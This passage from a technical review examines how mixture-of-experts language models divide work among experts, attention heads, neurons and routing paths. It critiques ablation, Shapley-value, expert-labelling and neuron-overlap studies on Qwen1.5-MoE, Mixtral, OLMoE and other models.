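Either result would fit the claim that the head works partly through this expert. But expert 59 is the one that appears in all of their geographical lists, so forcing it to run might improve answers even with the head intact. To rule this out, they would need to force expert 59 while the head is intact, and force other experts while the head is suppressed. The gate weight they gave the forced expert also matters, because a high weight would make the expert contribute more than it normally does.

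One paper uses integrated gradients to attribute an average of 28% of expert activations to specific attention heads. It gives the example of a route from head 13 in layer 22 to expert 48 in layer 21.

This route is impossible within one forward pass, because layer 21 finishes before layer 22 starts. The notation doesn't seem to explain the problem. The caption of a neuron table confirms that the superscript is the layer number, and the text places heads with superscripts 18 and 19 in layers around those numbers. The same ordering also appears elsewhere in the paper, which describes the same layer-21 expert as working "under the guidance of" the same layer-22 head.

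The code may number layers from 1 for heads and from 0 for experts, which would put the head and the expert in the same layer and make the route possible. Or the method may have linked components that were merely active together. A head could affect an earlier layer through the next word the model writes, since the model then reads that word as input, but ordinary gradients don't pass through the choice of a word. Without an explanation of the route, the 28% figure is hard to trust.

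The head-suppression experiment doesn't have this problem, since layer 19 comes before layer 20. It is the best evidence here that heads affect routing in Qwen1.5-MoE, and adding control heads could make it good evidence.

### Do these results conflict with the finding that expert layers outweigh attention?

That finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the claim that a single head can halve the gate weights. Li, Zhang and colleagues measured direct effects, whereas suppressing a head and then running the rest of the model measures a total effect.

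Suppose a head in layer 19 directly adds 0.1 to the score of an expert in layer 21. The head also brings in information about Canada, which causes the router in layer 20 to select an expert that adds 1.0 to the same score. Splitting the score by component attributes 0.1 to the head and 1.0 to the layer-20 expert. If we suppress the head, the score falls by 1.1, assuming the replacement expert in layer 20 adds nothing to it. Both measurements are correct, but only the second includes the head's effect on routing in layer 20.

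This explanation works less well for the pair that Li, Wang and colleagues emphasise. Only the experts of layer 19 and the attention step of layer 20 lie between head 12 in layer 19 and the router in layer 20, so the effect has few steps in which to grow.

The two studies also used different models and text. Li, Zhang and colleagues split the router scores of four models, and Qwen1.5-MoE was not one of them. They averaged over ordinary web text, where a head that matters only for questions about places would barely affect the average. Even if we take the 28% figure at face value, it leaves 72% for everything else, so expert layers could still contribute more.

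The results are compatible, but they don't show whether attention or expert layers have the larger total effect on routing. To compare them, a researcher would have to remove attention heads and experts one at a time in the same model, on the same prompts, and count how often each removal changes which experts a later layer selects.

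## Testing how experts share the work

Li, Wang and colleagues propose that experts divide the work of producing an answer through "basic-refinement", in which shared experts do general work, such as recognising the entity, and routed experts add the specific attribute. In their diagram for the prompt about Canada's capital, one shared expert recognises "capital" and another recognises "Canada". Routed experts then generate candidate capitals, match them to Canada and pick "Ottawa".

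There is good reason to expect something like this, because a shared expert processes every token, so training should push it towards skills that help with many kinds of text. Recognising a country helps with many questions, such as those about its capital, language or citizens. The name of one capital is useful much less often, so storing it in a network that always runs would waste space. If this account is right, neither kind of expert should be able to answer questions alone, and Li, Wang and colleagues found that neither can.

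### Running the model with fewer experts

They switched off some experts in every layer at once and measured performance on the twelve relations. The second column below shows the share of normally active expert neurons that still run, calculated from the experts' widths.

| Experts that run in each layer | Neurons kept | HIT@10 | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen1.5-MoE** | | | |
| Top routed expert only | 12.5% | 0 | 0 |
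| Top two routed experts only | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Shared only | 50% | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Shared and second-ranked routed expert | 62.5% | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Shared and top routed expert | 62.5% | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Shared and top two routed experts | 75% | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Shared and top four (default) | 100% | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| **Mixtral** | | | |
| None | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Top expert | 50% | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Top two (default) | 100% | 0.90 | 0.73 |
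| **OLMoE** | | | |
| One expert | 12.5% | 0.15–0.19 | near 0 |
| Three experts | 37.5% | 0.81 | – |
| Four experts | 50% | 0.83 | – |
| Eight (default) | 100% | 0.83 | 0.64 |

In Qwen1.5-MoE, the shared and routed experts depend on each other. The number of active neurons doesn't fully explain this, since OLMoE does well with 37.5% of its active neurons, while Qwen1.5-MoE fails with the 50% in its shared experts.

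But the result doesn't show which experts do which part of the task. If the shared experts recognised the entity and the relation, a model with only shared experts should at least produce the right kind of answer, which would be enough to score on some relations. One relation asks for a gender, and ten guesses of the right kind would almost always include the correct one. Two others ask for a single letter, which ten guesses would include about 38% of the time. If the average weights the relations equally, these three alone would bring HIT@10 to about 0.15. The actual figure is 0.03, so the model seems to have lost the general part of the task as well.

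A likely reason is that removing experts from every layer gives later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. The shared expert in layer 20 might recognise countries well in a normal run, but not after 19 layers have each skipped half their usual computation.

Removing experts in only one layer harms OLMoE far less than removing them in every layer. Engmann and colleagues removed seven of the eight selected experts at a single layer and token, starting with those that had the largest gate weights. In each of the five layers they tested between layer 0 and layer 9, this lowered the log-probability of the correct next token by at most 0.083 on average, which is like multiplying its probability by 0.92. If the loss were 0.083 in every layer except the last and the measured 0.431 in the last, and these losses simply added up, the total would be about 1.7. That loss is serious, but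 it would rarely push an answer to which the model gave a high probability out of the top ten. Yet keeping only one expert in every layer cut HIT@10 from 0.83 to below 0.2, so the damage probably compounds from layer to layer. It may also compound across tokens, which the single-layer test could not show because it left the experts for all other tokens in place.

The most surprising numbers in the table are 0.82 with the top routed expert and 0.04 with the second-ranked one. Engmann and colleagues also tested Qwen1.5-MoE at five layers, and found that removing the selected expert with the largest gate weight did not reliably do more harm than removing the one with the smallest. This leaves open why the top expert matters so much when the change covers the whole model.

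Qwen1.5-MoE may have something like the Super Experts that Su and colleagues found in other models. Routers rank these very highly at the first token, so keeping the top-ranked expert would leave a Super Expert running there, where it matters. Keeping the second-ranked one instead would switch it off, and the model would then fail at almost any task. A researcher could test this by running all the usual experts on the first token and the reduced set on the rest. If "shared and second-ranked" then did well, the original result would be weak evidence of how experts share factual work.

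Li, Wang and colleagues also infer an "effective expert threshold", meaning that a few experts capture most of the core knowledge and the rest add little. The averages do flatten quickly. However, a Mixtral expert is 14 times as wide as an OLMoE expert, so "one expert" means very different things in these models. It also matters whether the remaining gate weights were rescaled, which the paper doesn't specify. With rescaling, Mixtral's top expert would run at a weight of 1. Without it, OLMoE's single expert would write a much smaller vector than the usual eight do together, which could explain part of its failure.

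### Dividing credit between experts that need each other

Suppose a model answers a question only if experts A and B both run. Removing either one loses the answer, so together they seem to be worth two answers. If we start with neither expert and add one, nothing improves, so each seems to be worth nothing.

Averaging over all possible orders, as in the earlier example with two neurons, avoids both problems. This average is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s to divide the gains of a group among its members:

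$$\varphi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[V\big(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big) - V\big(S_i(R)\big)\Big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of experts, $R$ is an ordering of them, $S_i(R)$ is the set of experts before expert $i$ in $R$, and $V(S)$ is the model's performance when only the experts in $S$ can run. If A joins first, A adds 0 and B adds 1. If B joins first, B adds 0 and A adds 1. Each therefore gets 0.5, and the shares add up to one answer.

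The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing credit among experts that meets four conditions: the shares sum to the total, experts with identical effects get identical shares, an expert that never changes anything gets zero, and an expert's shares for two tests add up to its share for the tests combined.

Shapley values still can't show whether two experts complement or duplicate each other. If A and B could each supply the answer alone, whichever joined first would add 1 and the other would add 0, so each would get 0.5 again. To tell the cases apart, a researcher needs the interaction:

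$$I_{AB} = V(\{A,B\}) - V(\{A\}) - V(\{B\}) + V(\varnothing)$$

This is 1 when the experts work only together and −1 when either would do.

We can apply this to Qwen1.5-MoE by treating the shared experts of all layers as one component and the top routed experts as another. If we measure performance by HIT@10 and assume the model scores 0 with no experts, the shared component gets 0.425 and the routed component 0.395. The interaction is 0.79, so nearly all of the performance depends on having both components, and we can't tell from the almost equal split which one recognises Canada.

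*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* estimates Shapley values for all 256 experts in Mixtral. The tasks were arithmetic with large numbers (30 problems each for addition, subtraction and multiplication), identifying the language of 15 sentences in each of five languages, and naming the capitals of 20 or 30 countries (the paper gives both numbers). The study sampled 1,000 orderings of the experts because there are far too many to try them all. Even with the model's parameters compressed to 4 bits, the computation took almost nine days on one GPU.

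**Expert 3 in layer 1, counting from 0, dominated on every task.** Removing it lowered the average accuracy of 87.8% by 16%, while removing the other seven experts in the layer made little difference. It is also the only Mixtral expert on Su and colleagues' list of Super Experts, which they compiled from the size of expert outputs. The agreement between two such different methods is good evidence that the model depends on this expert. It also suggests that a high Shapley value on capitals may not mean that an expert holds knowledge of capitals.

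Beyond the early layers, the results varied more between tasks. In layers 6 to 31, contributions to tasks of the same type were highly correlated, but contributions to different types were not. For capitals, the first and last layers contributed most and the middle layers very little. This is hard to reconcile with Lu and colleagues' results for Mixtral, in which restoring a middle band of layers recovered part of the preference for the correct answer. The two studies used different prompts and measured different effects, but the Shapley estimates for capitals may also be too noisy to detect small contributions. With 30 questions, a single answer changes accuracy by more than three percentage points, and the model initially got only 70% right.

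Another problem is that most of the models in the average are badly damaged. When experts are added in a random order, half of the others are missing, on average, when a given expert joins. The study also found that removing the 40 experts with the highest arithmetic scores cut the model's accuracy on school maths problems from about 65% to zero. A model without half of its experts would often be missing many of these 40, and adding one more expert to it would achieve nothing, however useful that expert is in the intact model.

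Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts, more than a quarter of the total, reduced performance by only 14%, about as much as removing one high-scoring expert. So the scores separate important experts from unimportant ones, at least at the extremes. Removing 70 random experts for comparison would show how much of the small drop is due to the ranking.

### Blocking the top experts for each relation

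Li, Wang and colleagues also blocked the routed experts that held the most high-scoring neurons for a relation. This avoids some of the problems with switching off experts everywhere, because it leaves most of each layer intact. The table gives the MRR before and after they blocked the top ten experts.

| Relation | Qwen1.5-MoE | OLMoE | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and capital | 0.71 → 0.40 | 1.00 → 0.76 | 1.00 → 0.93 |
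| Country and language | 0.94 → 0.92 | 0.96 → 0.68 | 0.98 → 0.97 |
| Name and birthplace | 0.85 → 0.81 | 0.82 → 0.60 | 0.87 → 0.87 |
| Name and religion | 0.36 → 0.37 | 0.44 → 0.44 | 0.87 → 0.82 |
| Job and place of work | 0.45 → 0.51 | 0.52 → 0.52 | 0.61 → 0.58 |
| Occupation and age | 0.22 → 0.36 | 0.36 → 0.40 | 0.35 → 0.58 |
| Occupation and gender | 0.95 → 0.96 | 0.95 → 0.55 | 0.97 → 0.97 |
| Fruit and inside colour | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.76 → 0.41 | 0.74 → 0.56 |
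| Object and broader class | 0.83 → 0.79 | 0.80 → 0.66 | 0.76 → 0.72 |
| Adjective and opposite | 0.60 → 0.53 | 0.67 → 0.58 | 0.75 → 0.73 |
| Word and first letter | 0.96 → 0.92 | 0.79 → 0.48 | 1.00 → 0.99 |
| Word and last letter | 0.27 → 0.12 | 0.12 → 0.08 | 0.95 → 0.68 |

According to the published abstract, OLMoE "suffers severe degradation (76% drop)", while Qwen1.5-MoE drops only 43% on geographic tasks. The 76% figure looks like a misreading, because OLMoE's MRR on capitals falls to 0.76, which is a drop of 24%. OLMoE's largest drop in the table is 46%, on fruit colours. Qwen1.5-MoE, which the abstract presents as more robust, loses more than OLMoE on capitals.

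The evidence supports the broader claim better than the headline one. Blocking the chosen experts lowers MRR, averaged over the twelve relations, by about 7% in Qwen1.5-MoE, 25% in OLMoE and 5% in Mixtral. But without a comparison that blocks random experts, it's unclear how much of OLMoE's loss is specific to the chosen ones.

In Qwen1.5-MoE, blocking the top five experts for capitals, including expert 48 in layer 21, lowers the MRR only from 0.71 to 0.68. The MRR falls to 0.40 when the next five, which the paper doesn't name, are also blocked. These results suggest that expert 48 isn't a core expert behind the model's loss on capitals, although Li, Wang and colleagues cite it as one. Perhaps other experts can substitute for the first five but not for all ten, or perhaps counting high-scoring neurons ranked the most important experts too low.

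They also conclude that geographic knowledge relies on a few core experts, while knowledge of objects is spread more widely. The examples they cite, capitals and broader classes, fit this conclusion, but two other results don't. The language relation is geographic but barely changes in Qwen1.5-MoE, and fruit colours are attributes of objects but decline sharply in all three models.

### What makes a model robust?

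Li, Wang and colleagues attribute Qwen1.5-MoE's robustness to its depth and its shared experts. Comparing it with OLMoE can't show how much each contributes, because Qwen1.5-MoE has both more layers (24 against 16) and a shared expert. Mixtral is the most robust of the three and has no shared expert, so shared experts can't be necessary for robustness.

The ranking of the three models is consistent with their differences in depth, but also with other differences between them, such as active parameters, of which Mixtral has the most and OLMoE the fewest. Upcycling could also have left more overlap between the experts in Qwen1.5-MoE and perhaps in Mixtral.

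Li, Wang and colleagues suggest another explanation for Mixtral's robustness, which is that its router selects each expert more often. An expert has a one in four chance of being selected in Mixtral, one in eight in OLMoE and one in fifteen in Qwen1.5-MoE. If this were the only reason, OLMoE should be more robust than Qwen1.5-MoE, but it isn't.

A fair test of shared experts requires models that are otherwise identical. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained such a pair in *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts*. Both models had 498 million parameters, used the same data and tokenizer, and ran eight of 66 experts per layer. In one model, two of the eight were shared.

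They first zeroed each expert in turn and measured the rise in perplexity. Removing a shared expert raised perplexity far more than removing a routed one at all three training stages they examined. Some of this gap is inevitable because a shared expert runs on every token, while a routed expert in this model runs on about 9% of them.

The second test is more informative. It replaced the router's choices with random ones, one layer at a time. In early and middle layers, this raised perplexity much less in the model with shared experts, so shared experts do seem to make a layer more tolerant of bad routing.

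The reason may give less support to the basic-refinement account. Li, Ma and colleagues found that shared experts dominate the layer's output, so changing the routed experts has little effect. When they sampled different sets of routed experts for the same token, the layer's output varied about a tenth as much as in the model without shared experts. A layer can tolerate bad routing because the shared experts can do the routed experts' work, or because the routed experts were contributing little.

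Activating more routed experts also helped less in models with shared experts. Raising the number of active experts from six to ten lowered perplexity by 0.87 to 2.23 in models of four sizes without shared experts. With shared experts, the improvement was at most 0.58, and two of the four models got slightly worse. These results measure how well small models predict text in general, so routed experts could still be essential for the few tokens that depend on a particular fact.

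The neuron results don't support a general role for the shared experts either, but they don't rule one out. Li, Wang and colleagues report that the top shared-expert neurons for capitals and those for languages typically overlap by less than 5%, and conclude that the shared experts' role is specific to the task. If the shared experts mainly recognised countries, you'd expect the same neurons to matter for both relations. However, the log-probability gain measures only direct effects, so a neuron that recognised Canada and passed this on to later layers could be missing from both lists.

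### A "standing committee" of routed experts

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that some routed experts do general work even in models that have shared experts. They gave OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B exam questions from nine domains, such as mathematics, law and medicine, and looked for experts that the router uses in all of them:

1. At the last token of each question, record the softmax of the router scores over all routed experts, and average it within each domain.
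2. Keep the experts that rank among the top $k$ in more than 80% of the domains, where $k$ is the number the router selects.
3. From these, keep each expert unless another has both a better average rank and a steadier one.

This leaves one to five experts per layer, which Wang, Xu and colleagues call the standing committee. In layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 routed experts receive 70.5% of the routing weight, although the model also has two shared experts.

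Reading only the last token probably exaggerates the effect. Multiple-choice prompts usually end in the same words whatever the subject, so a router that responds to those words will select the same experts for law and chemistry.

Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on ordinary web text in ten languages, which they grouped into four domains. They again found small committees, but in the 14 layers they list, only eight of the 28 members were also on the committees for exam questions. Chance would give about one, so some experts do seem to be generalists. But most members changed with the type of text, so the committees are not "domain-invariant" in a strong sense.

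They also claim that committee members handle reasoning and syntax, while other experts supply specialised knowledge. Their evidence is a chart that marks a word-expert pair if the word repeatedly activates that expert in at least three of the nine domains. Words like "the" and "which" occur in every domain, but a chemical symbol rarely occurs in three, so it is unlikely to be marked, whichever experts process it. The chart would therefore look much the same if committee members also handled chemistry.

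Finally, they masked the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time, rescaling the remaining weights. Three of the layers gave these results:

| Layer masked | Committee members | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 39% | 58% | 3% |
| 2 | 3 | 12% | 52% | 36% |
| 10 | 1 | 9% | 55% | 36% |
| 26 | 2 | 3% | 59% | 38% |

Masking a single expert in layer 10 apparently removes three quarters of the correct answers, but the scores are too low to be explained by loss of knowledge. The questions have four options, so guessing would get about 25% of them right. With layer 26 masked, only 5% of the model's answers were right. Perhaps the model often wrote something that wasn't a valid option, and the scoring counted this as wrong. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare committees with random experts, or with other experts that the router uses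 equally often.

### Masking experts at different depths

If experts overlap more in some layers than in others, disabling experts in those layers should do less harm. In *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking*, Sharma, Godbole and Shrivastava (2026) tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 40 layers and selects eight of 256 routed experts in each. They ranked the experts in each layer by the overall size of their weights, disabled the lowest-ranked, and let the router select from the rest. The model then translated programs from one programming language to another, and they counted an output as acceptable if it was identical or very similar to the intact model's.

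Disabling 40% of the experts in each region gave these results on 100 programs:

| Region | Layers | Experts disabled | Acceptable outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0–9 | 1,020 | 64 |
| Middle | 10–29 | 2,040 | 67 |
| Late | 30–39 | 1,020 | 80 |

The early and late regions are the same size, so the difference between them suggests that the late layers tolerate losing experts better. The middle region is twice as large and lost twice as many experts as the early region, but the model did about as well, so the middle layers may each be less fragile than the early ones.

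On 300 programs, disabling 40% of the experts in the late layers produced 249 acceptable outputs, while disabling 30% in every layer produced 150. The second policy disabled three times as many experts, so it was bound to look worse. In a final test on 500 programs, Sharma and colleagues disabled half of the experts in the last five layers, and 419 outputs were acceptable. Each result comes from a single run, and the top-ranked policies scored too close together to tell which is best.

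They also reduced the number of selected experts from eight to six without disabling any, and all 100 outputs remained acceptable. Disabling 40% of the late experts left 80 acceptable, and combining the two changes left 77. They interpret the combined result as a sign that the changes don't combine well, but selecting fewer experts made at most a few more outputs unacceptable.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that late layers tolerate masking because their router scores are nearly equal, which could mean that the experts are interchangeable. This can't be the full explanation, because they also describe early-layer routing as diffuse, and masking did more harm there. A simpler reason is that a change in layer 5 affects 34 later layers, while a change in layer 38 affects only one.

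In OLMoE, by contrast, Engmann and colleagues found that removing experts did the most harm in the last layer, out of the six they tested. Removing seven of that layer's eight selected experts lowered the log-probability of the correct token by 0.431 on average, over five times the drop in any of the other five layers. The log-probability barely changed for most tokens (the median drop was below 0.02), but it fell by at least 2.6 for the worst-affected 5%.

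The two experiments used different models and different interventions. Sharma and colleagues let the router choose replacement experts, which may be easy to find in the late layers. Engmann and colleagues allowed no replacements, and the last layer has no later layers to make up for the loss. Engmann and colleagues also changed only one token at a time, so an early layer could still pass on undamaged information from all the other tokens, whereas Sharma and colleagues damaged the early layers on every token.

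Neither study tested factual recall. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the experts with the most high-scoring neurons for facts are nearly all in the last third of the model. Translating code may depend little on these experts, so a model could lose many late experts and still translate code well, but fail to recall facts such as capital cities. Testing the model with the same masks on questions with known answers would settle this, especially if the experimenter also masked experts with large weights.

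## Choosing between neurons, experts, groups and paths

The experiments in the previous section switched off experts as if each were a natural part of the model. Some researchers consider the expert the right level of description, while others prefer the neurons inside it or the path, which is the sequence of experts a token visits from layer to layer.

### Labelling an expert automatically

Part of the case for experts is practical. OLMoE has over a million expert neurons but only 1,024 experts, so if one sentence could describe each expert, a person could read the whole list in an afternoon. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee generate such sentences automatically:

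1. Run the model on 2 million tokens of varied text, in passages of 32 tokens.
2. For each expert, score every passage by the longest vector that the expert adds to the residual stream at any token $t$ in it, $\max_t\, g_n(t)\,\lVert E_n(z_t)\rVert$. Keep the 40 passages with the highest scores.
3. Show 20 of them to a language model (Gemini 3 Flash Preview), along with the three tokens that the expert promotes most at its peaks, and ask for a one-sentence label.
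4. Show the label to the language model again, with ten other top passages for this expert and ten for other experts in the same layer, and ask which passages fit.

They labelled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE, three of Qwen3-30B-A3B and three of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, another open model. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8. The labels are much narrower than "law" or "biology". One expert in layer 15 of OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and one in layer 14 completes the rules of role-playing games. In layer 44 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, where Lu and colleagues found expert 69, expert 12 responds to Iranian provinces, counties and districts.

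Some labels fail because the language model bases them too heavily on a few striking passages. Expert 10 in layer 15 of OLMoE responds to the words that come before all sorts of verbs. The language model labelled it as predicting verbs of achievement, based on passages with "defeat" and "prevail". Using that label, the scorer rejected passages with "pull" and "call", and recognised only one in ten of the expert's own passages.

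A more general problem is that an expert's strongest passages may not resemble the text it usually processes. A typical OLMoE expert runs on about 250,000 of the 2 million tokens, but its label is based on 20 passages. Lasy and colleagues retested the method, counting a passage as positive if it contained any token that the router had sent to the expert. They used a stricter scorer and 15 positive passages for every 85 negative ones. The average F1 score was 0.305 for OLMoE and 0.383 for GPT-OSS-20B. Always answering "yes" would score 0.26 on this test, only slightly below the OLMoE labels, and 0.67 on Herbst and colleagues' test, where half the passages are positive.

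Lasy and colleagues' own descriptions, which they build from sparse autoencoder features, scored 0.602 and 0.492. Their test somewhat favours these descriptions, because it measures how well a description predicts routing, and they designed their method to explain routing. Herbst and colleagues describe what an expert is doing when it changes the residual stream most. Both kinds of description can be useful, but Herbst and colleagues' labels don't necessarily cover everything an expert does.

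### Trigger and target words

Herbst and colleagues also tested whether labelled experts promote the words that their labels suggest. For each label, Gemini wrote sentences, which the researchers checked by hand. Each sentence had a trigger word, on which the expert should run, and a target word, which the expert should make more likely. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is "the" and the target is "room". The researchers tested ten randomly chosen experts in each of layers 4, 9 and 14 of OLMoE, with 20 sentences per expert, and ranked all 64 experts in the layer by direct logit attribution to the target word.

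In most cases, the labelled expert was the top contributor or among the top eight. On control sentences written for other experts in the same layer, 80% of the time the router did not select the labelled expert, and that expert contributed almost nothing to the target.

Any selected expert that raises the target's logit at all ranks in the top eight, because OLMoE selects eight experts and the other 56 contribute exactly zero. Only the cases in which the expert ranked first show that it was the main contributor in its layer.

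The controls are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a typical OLMoE expert is inactive on 87.5% of tokens. Still, the router consistently selected the labelled experts on matching sentences, so the labels do predict routing on such sentences.

Herbst and colleagues claim that the test captures "the true causal mechanics of the model", but they didn't intervene on anything. To show that the expert matters for the target word, they would have to remove it at the trigger and check whether this does more damage than removing another selected expert.

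### Are neurons in experts easier to interpret?

Herbst and colleagues found that neurons in experts are cleaner than those in dense models, which is a further reason to expect experts to be interpretable. They compared six mixture-of-experts models with six dense ones on 58 concepts, such as whether a token is a noun, part of a denominator or part of a function call. For each concept, they trained classifiers that read between one and 64 neurons. In the mixture-of-experts models, classifiers that read a single neuron often scored nearly as well as those that read many, while in the dense models they did much worse. OLMoE beat the dense OLMo-7B, although OLMo-7B uses several times as many parameters per token.

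This comparison favours the mixture-of-experts models in two ways. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues report the best classifier from any layer and any expert, which gives OLMoE 1,024 chances to do well and OLMo-7B only 32. They also test each expert only on the tokens routed to it, which the router has already partly sorted. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are nouns, a classifier that always predicts "noun" has an F1 score of 0.95 without reading any neuron. They balanced the tokens before this filtering but don't mention doing so afterwards.

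They also found that neurons are cleaner in models that activate a smaller fraction of their experts, but such models tend to have more experts to choose from. Mixtral has 256 in total and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144. A fairer test would divide the dense layers into as many blocks of neurons as the other model has experts, and report how much better each classifier does than always giving the same answer.

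An expert may respond to unrelated topics even if its individual neurons are more specialized. For example, some of its neurons could respond only to medical conditions and others only to electronic components.

### One expert, several unrelated jobs

Lasy and colleagues report an expert whose description covers exactly these two subjects, and they think such experts are normal. According to their superposed-specialisation hypothesis, each expert specialises in a collection of narrow, largely unrelated features. Text contains far more topics and constructions than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle several. The disagreement is over whether the features that share an expert are related.

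Researchers give two reasons to expect a single expert to handle unrelated topics. The first is interference. If an expert used the same neurons for medical conditions and for symptoms, the two would often be active together and their signals would mix. Medical conditions and electronic components rarely occur together, so an expert can reuse neurons for both with little interference. The second is load balancing. If a training batch were mostly legal text, the penalty for uneven loads would push the router to spread legal tokens over all the experts, including those that mainly handle chemistry.

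The second argument applies only when each batch covers few subjects. OLMoE's batches contain 4 million tokens, so the argument probably doesn't apply to that model unless training balances the load within smaller parts of a batch.

The main evidence is that an expert's most predictive features fall into about 11 groups, whereas Lasy and colleagues would expect one group if each expert had a single subject. But all the features in a layer formed only about 50 groups, so a purely medical expert might still cover several. Lasy and colleagues also assigned each feature to at most one expert, which could separate related features.

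Even so, features that share an expert are more alike than randomly chosen features. The interference argument predicts the opposite, because a router that avoided interference would keep similar features apart. The results are good evidence that individual experts have several functions, but they don't support the interference explanation.

### Different neurons inside the same expert

If several subjects share an expert, do they also share its neurons? Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, find that they mostly don't. They score a neuron by the size of the vectors it adds to the residual stream over all the text from a domain $d$:

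$$I_i(d) = \lVert v_i \rVert \sqrt{\sum_{t \in d} \big(g_n(t)\, h_i(t)\big)^2}$$

The study used nine sets of text. Chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each had one set for generation and one of multiple-choice questions, and the ninth set was code. In each layer, the study kept the top 6.25% of routed neurons for each set. Depending on the model, two samples from the same set shared 58–74% of these neurons, while different sets shared 15–24%.

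Routing alone would produce some of this difference. If mathematics mostly uses expert A and chat mostly uses expert B, the two tasks' top neurons will differ even if each expert works the same way on both. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculate the largest overlap possible given the number of top neurons in each expert.

Take a layer with two experts of ten neurons each, and keep the top eight neurons for each subject. Medicine has six in A and two in B, and mathematics has three in A and five in B. If each expert's neurons had the same order of importance for both subjects, the three mathematics neurons in A would be among medicine's six, and medicine's two neurons in B would be among mathematics' five. The subjects would share 3 + 2 = 5 of their eight neurons, or 62.5%. If they share only four, the order inside at least one expert must have changed. In general, the bound is

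$$O_{\max} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_n \min\big(c_n(d),\, c_n(d')\big)$$

where $c_n(d)$ is the number of top neurons for domain $d$ in expert $n$, and $k$ is the total for the layer.

| Model | Overlap, same set of text | Overlap, different sets | Bound for different sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.1% | 16.3% | 28.9% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 69.7% | 18.7% | 31.8% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 57.8% | 15.2% | 48.5% |
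| OLMoE | 74.3% | 23.7% | 39.9% |

The overlap between different sets is well below the bound in every model, so domains do use different neurons inside the experts they share. But the bounds themselves are low. In OLMoE, two domains could share at most 40% of their top neurons even if every expert kept its neurons in the same order. So most of the difference between domains appears in how many top neurons each expert contributes, which an analyst could see without looking inside the experts. (These counts also depend on how strongly the neurons respond, so they don't measure routing alone.)

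The neurons might also differ simply because the domains contain different words. To test this, Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the 6 to 11 token types, depending on the model, that appeared in every sample. In OLMoE, the overlap between different sets doubled to 48%, while the overlap within a set rose to 86%. Vocabulary explains part of the difference, but the model also uses different neurons for the same token in different contexts.

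The top neurons vary with a text's format as well as its subject. Generation and multiple-choice texts on the same subject share 35% of their top neurons on average, compared with 61–67% for two samples of the same subject and format.

This neuron-level description warrants caution for two reasons. The score measures the size of a neuron's output, not whether that output helps, and Yu and Ananiadou found that silencing the most active neurons in dense models did no harm. The sets are also far too large to describe one neuron at a time. The top 6.25% of neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B is about 295,000 neurons.

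### Groups of experts

A group of experts can describe a domain with far fewer parts than a list of neurons. Zhou and colleagues took the top neurons that belonged to only one domain and looked for experts with an unusually large share of them. These "enriched" experts are 13–23% of all experts but hold 66–83% of the domain-exclusive neurons.

Such a group is more useful in some models than in others. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a domain's enriched experts receive 40% of the router's selections on text from that domain and 14% on other text. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the figures are 27% and 23%, so knowing which experts ran reveals little about the domain.

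Analysts also have to choose a threshold for including members in a group. A stricter threshold gives a smaller group, and nothing in the model determines which threshold is right. Calling a group a unit would require evidence that its members achieve something together that they don't achieve separately. Lu and colleagues could not show this for their pair of experts in Mixtral.

### Paths as units of meaning

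Ye and colleagues accept that a single expert does unrelated jobs, but argue that the sequence of experts has a single meaning. They define a token's path as the highest-scoring expert in each of several consecutive layers. They plotted the paths of 500 colons in Qwen3-30B-A3B and found that colons in Python type annotations, before lists and in clock times follow visibly different paths. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports a similar difference for "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank", where 86% of the experts differ, though this is a single pair of phrases.

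Ye and colleagues ran about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish through GPT-OSS-20B and grouped the tokens that took identical paths through layers 8 to 16. One group contains "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another contains "cholesterol", "sugar", a Chinese term for blood lipids and the Spanish word for fat. An expert that handles both medical conditions and electronic components could be on two such paths without making either ambiguous.

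They also compared the part of the residual stream that affects router scores with the part that doesn't. In each layer, they sorted tokens into 32 clusters using one part, the other part, or the whole stream, and grouped tokens that were in the same clusters throughout layers 8 to 16. Ten tokens from a typical group included 4.3 different token types when they used the part that affects routing, 1.1 when they used the other part, and 1.4 when they used the whole stream.

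This is good evidence that routing groups different words by meaning. It's weaker evidence that each path has a single meaning, because at least 95% of the groups passed an automated check for interpretability whichever part of the stream they came from. Tokens that match in nine consecutive layers are bound to be similar, and almost any narrow enough group would look coherent. To show that paths are better units than experts, Ye and colleagues would need to compare the path groups with equally small groups of tokens that all use one expert.

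### Why rare paths are hard to test

GPT-OSS-20B has 32 experts per layer, so there are $32^9$, or about 35 trillion, possible paths through nine layers. Ten million tokens could cover at most one in 3.5 million of them. For all 16 layers of OLMoE, the number is

$$64^{16} \approx 7.9 \times 10^{28}$$

OLMoE's training data contained about 5 trillion tokens. If each token had followed a different path, they would have covered only about one in $10^{16}$ of the possible paths, counting only the top expert in each layer. Counting every set of eight experts that the router could select in each layer gives roughly $10^{154}$ paths.

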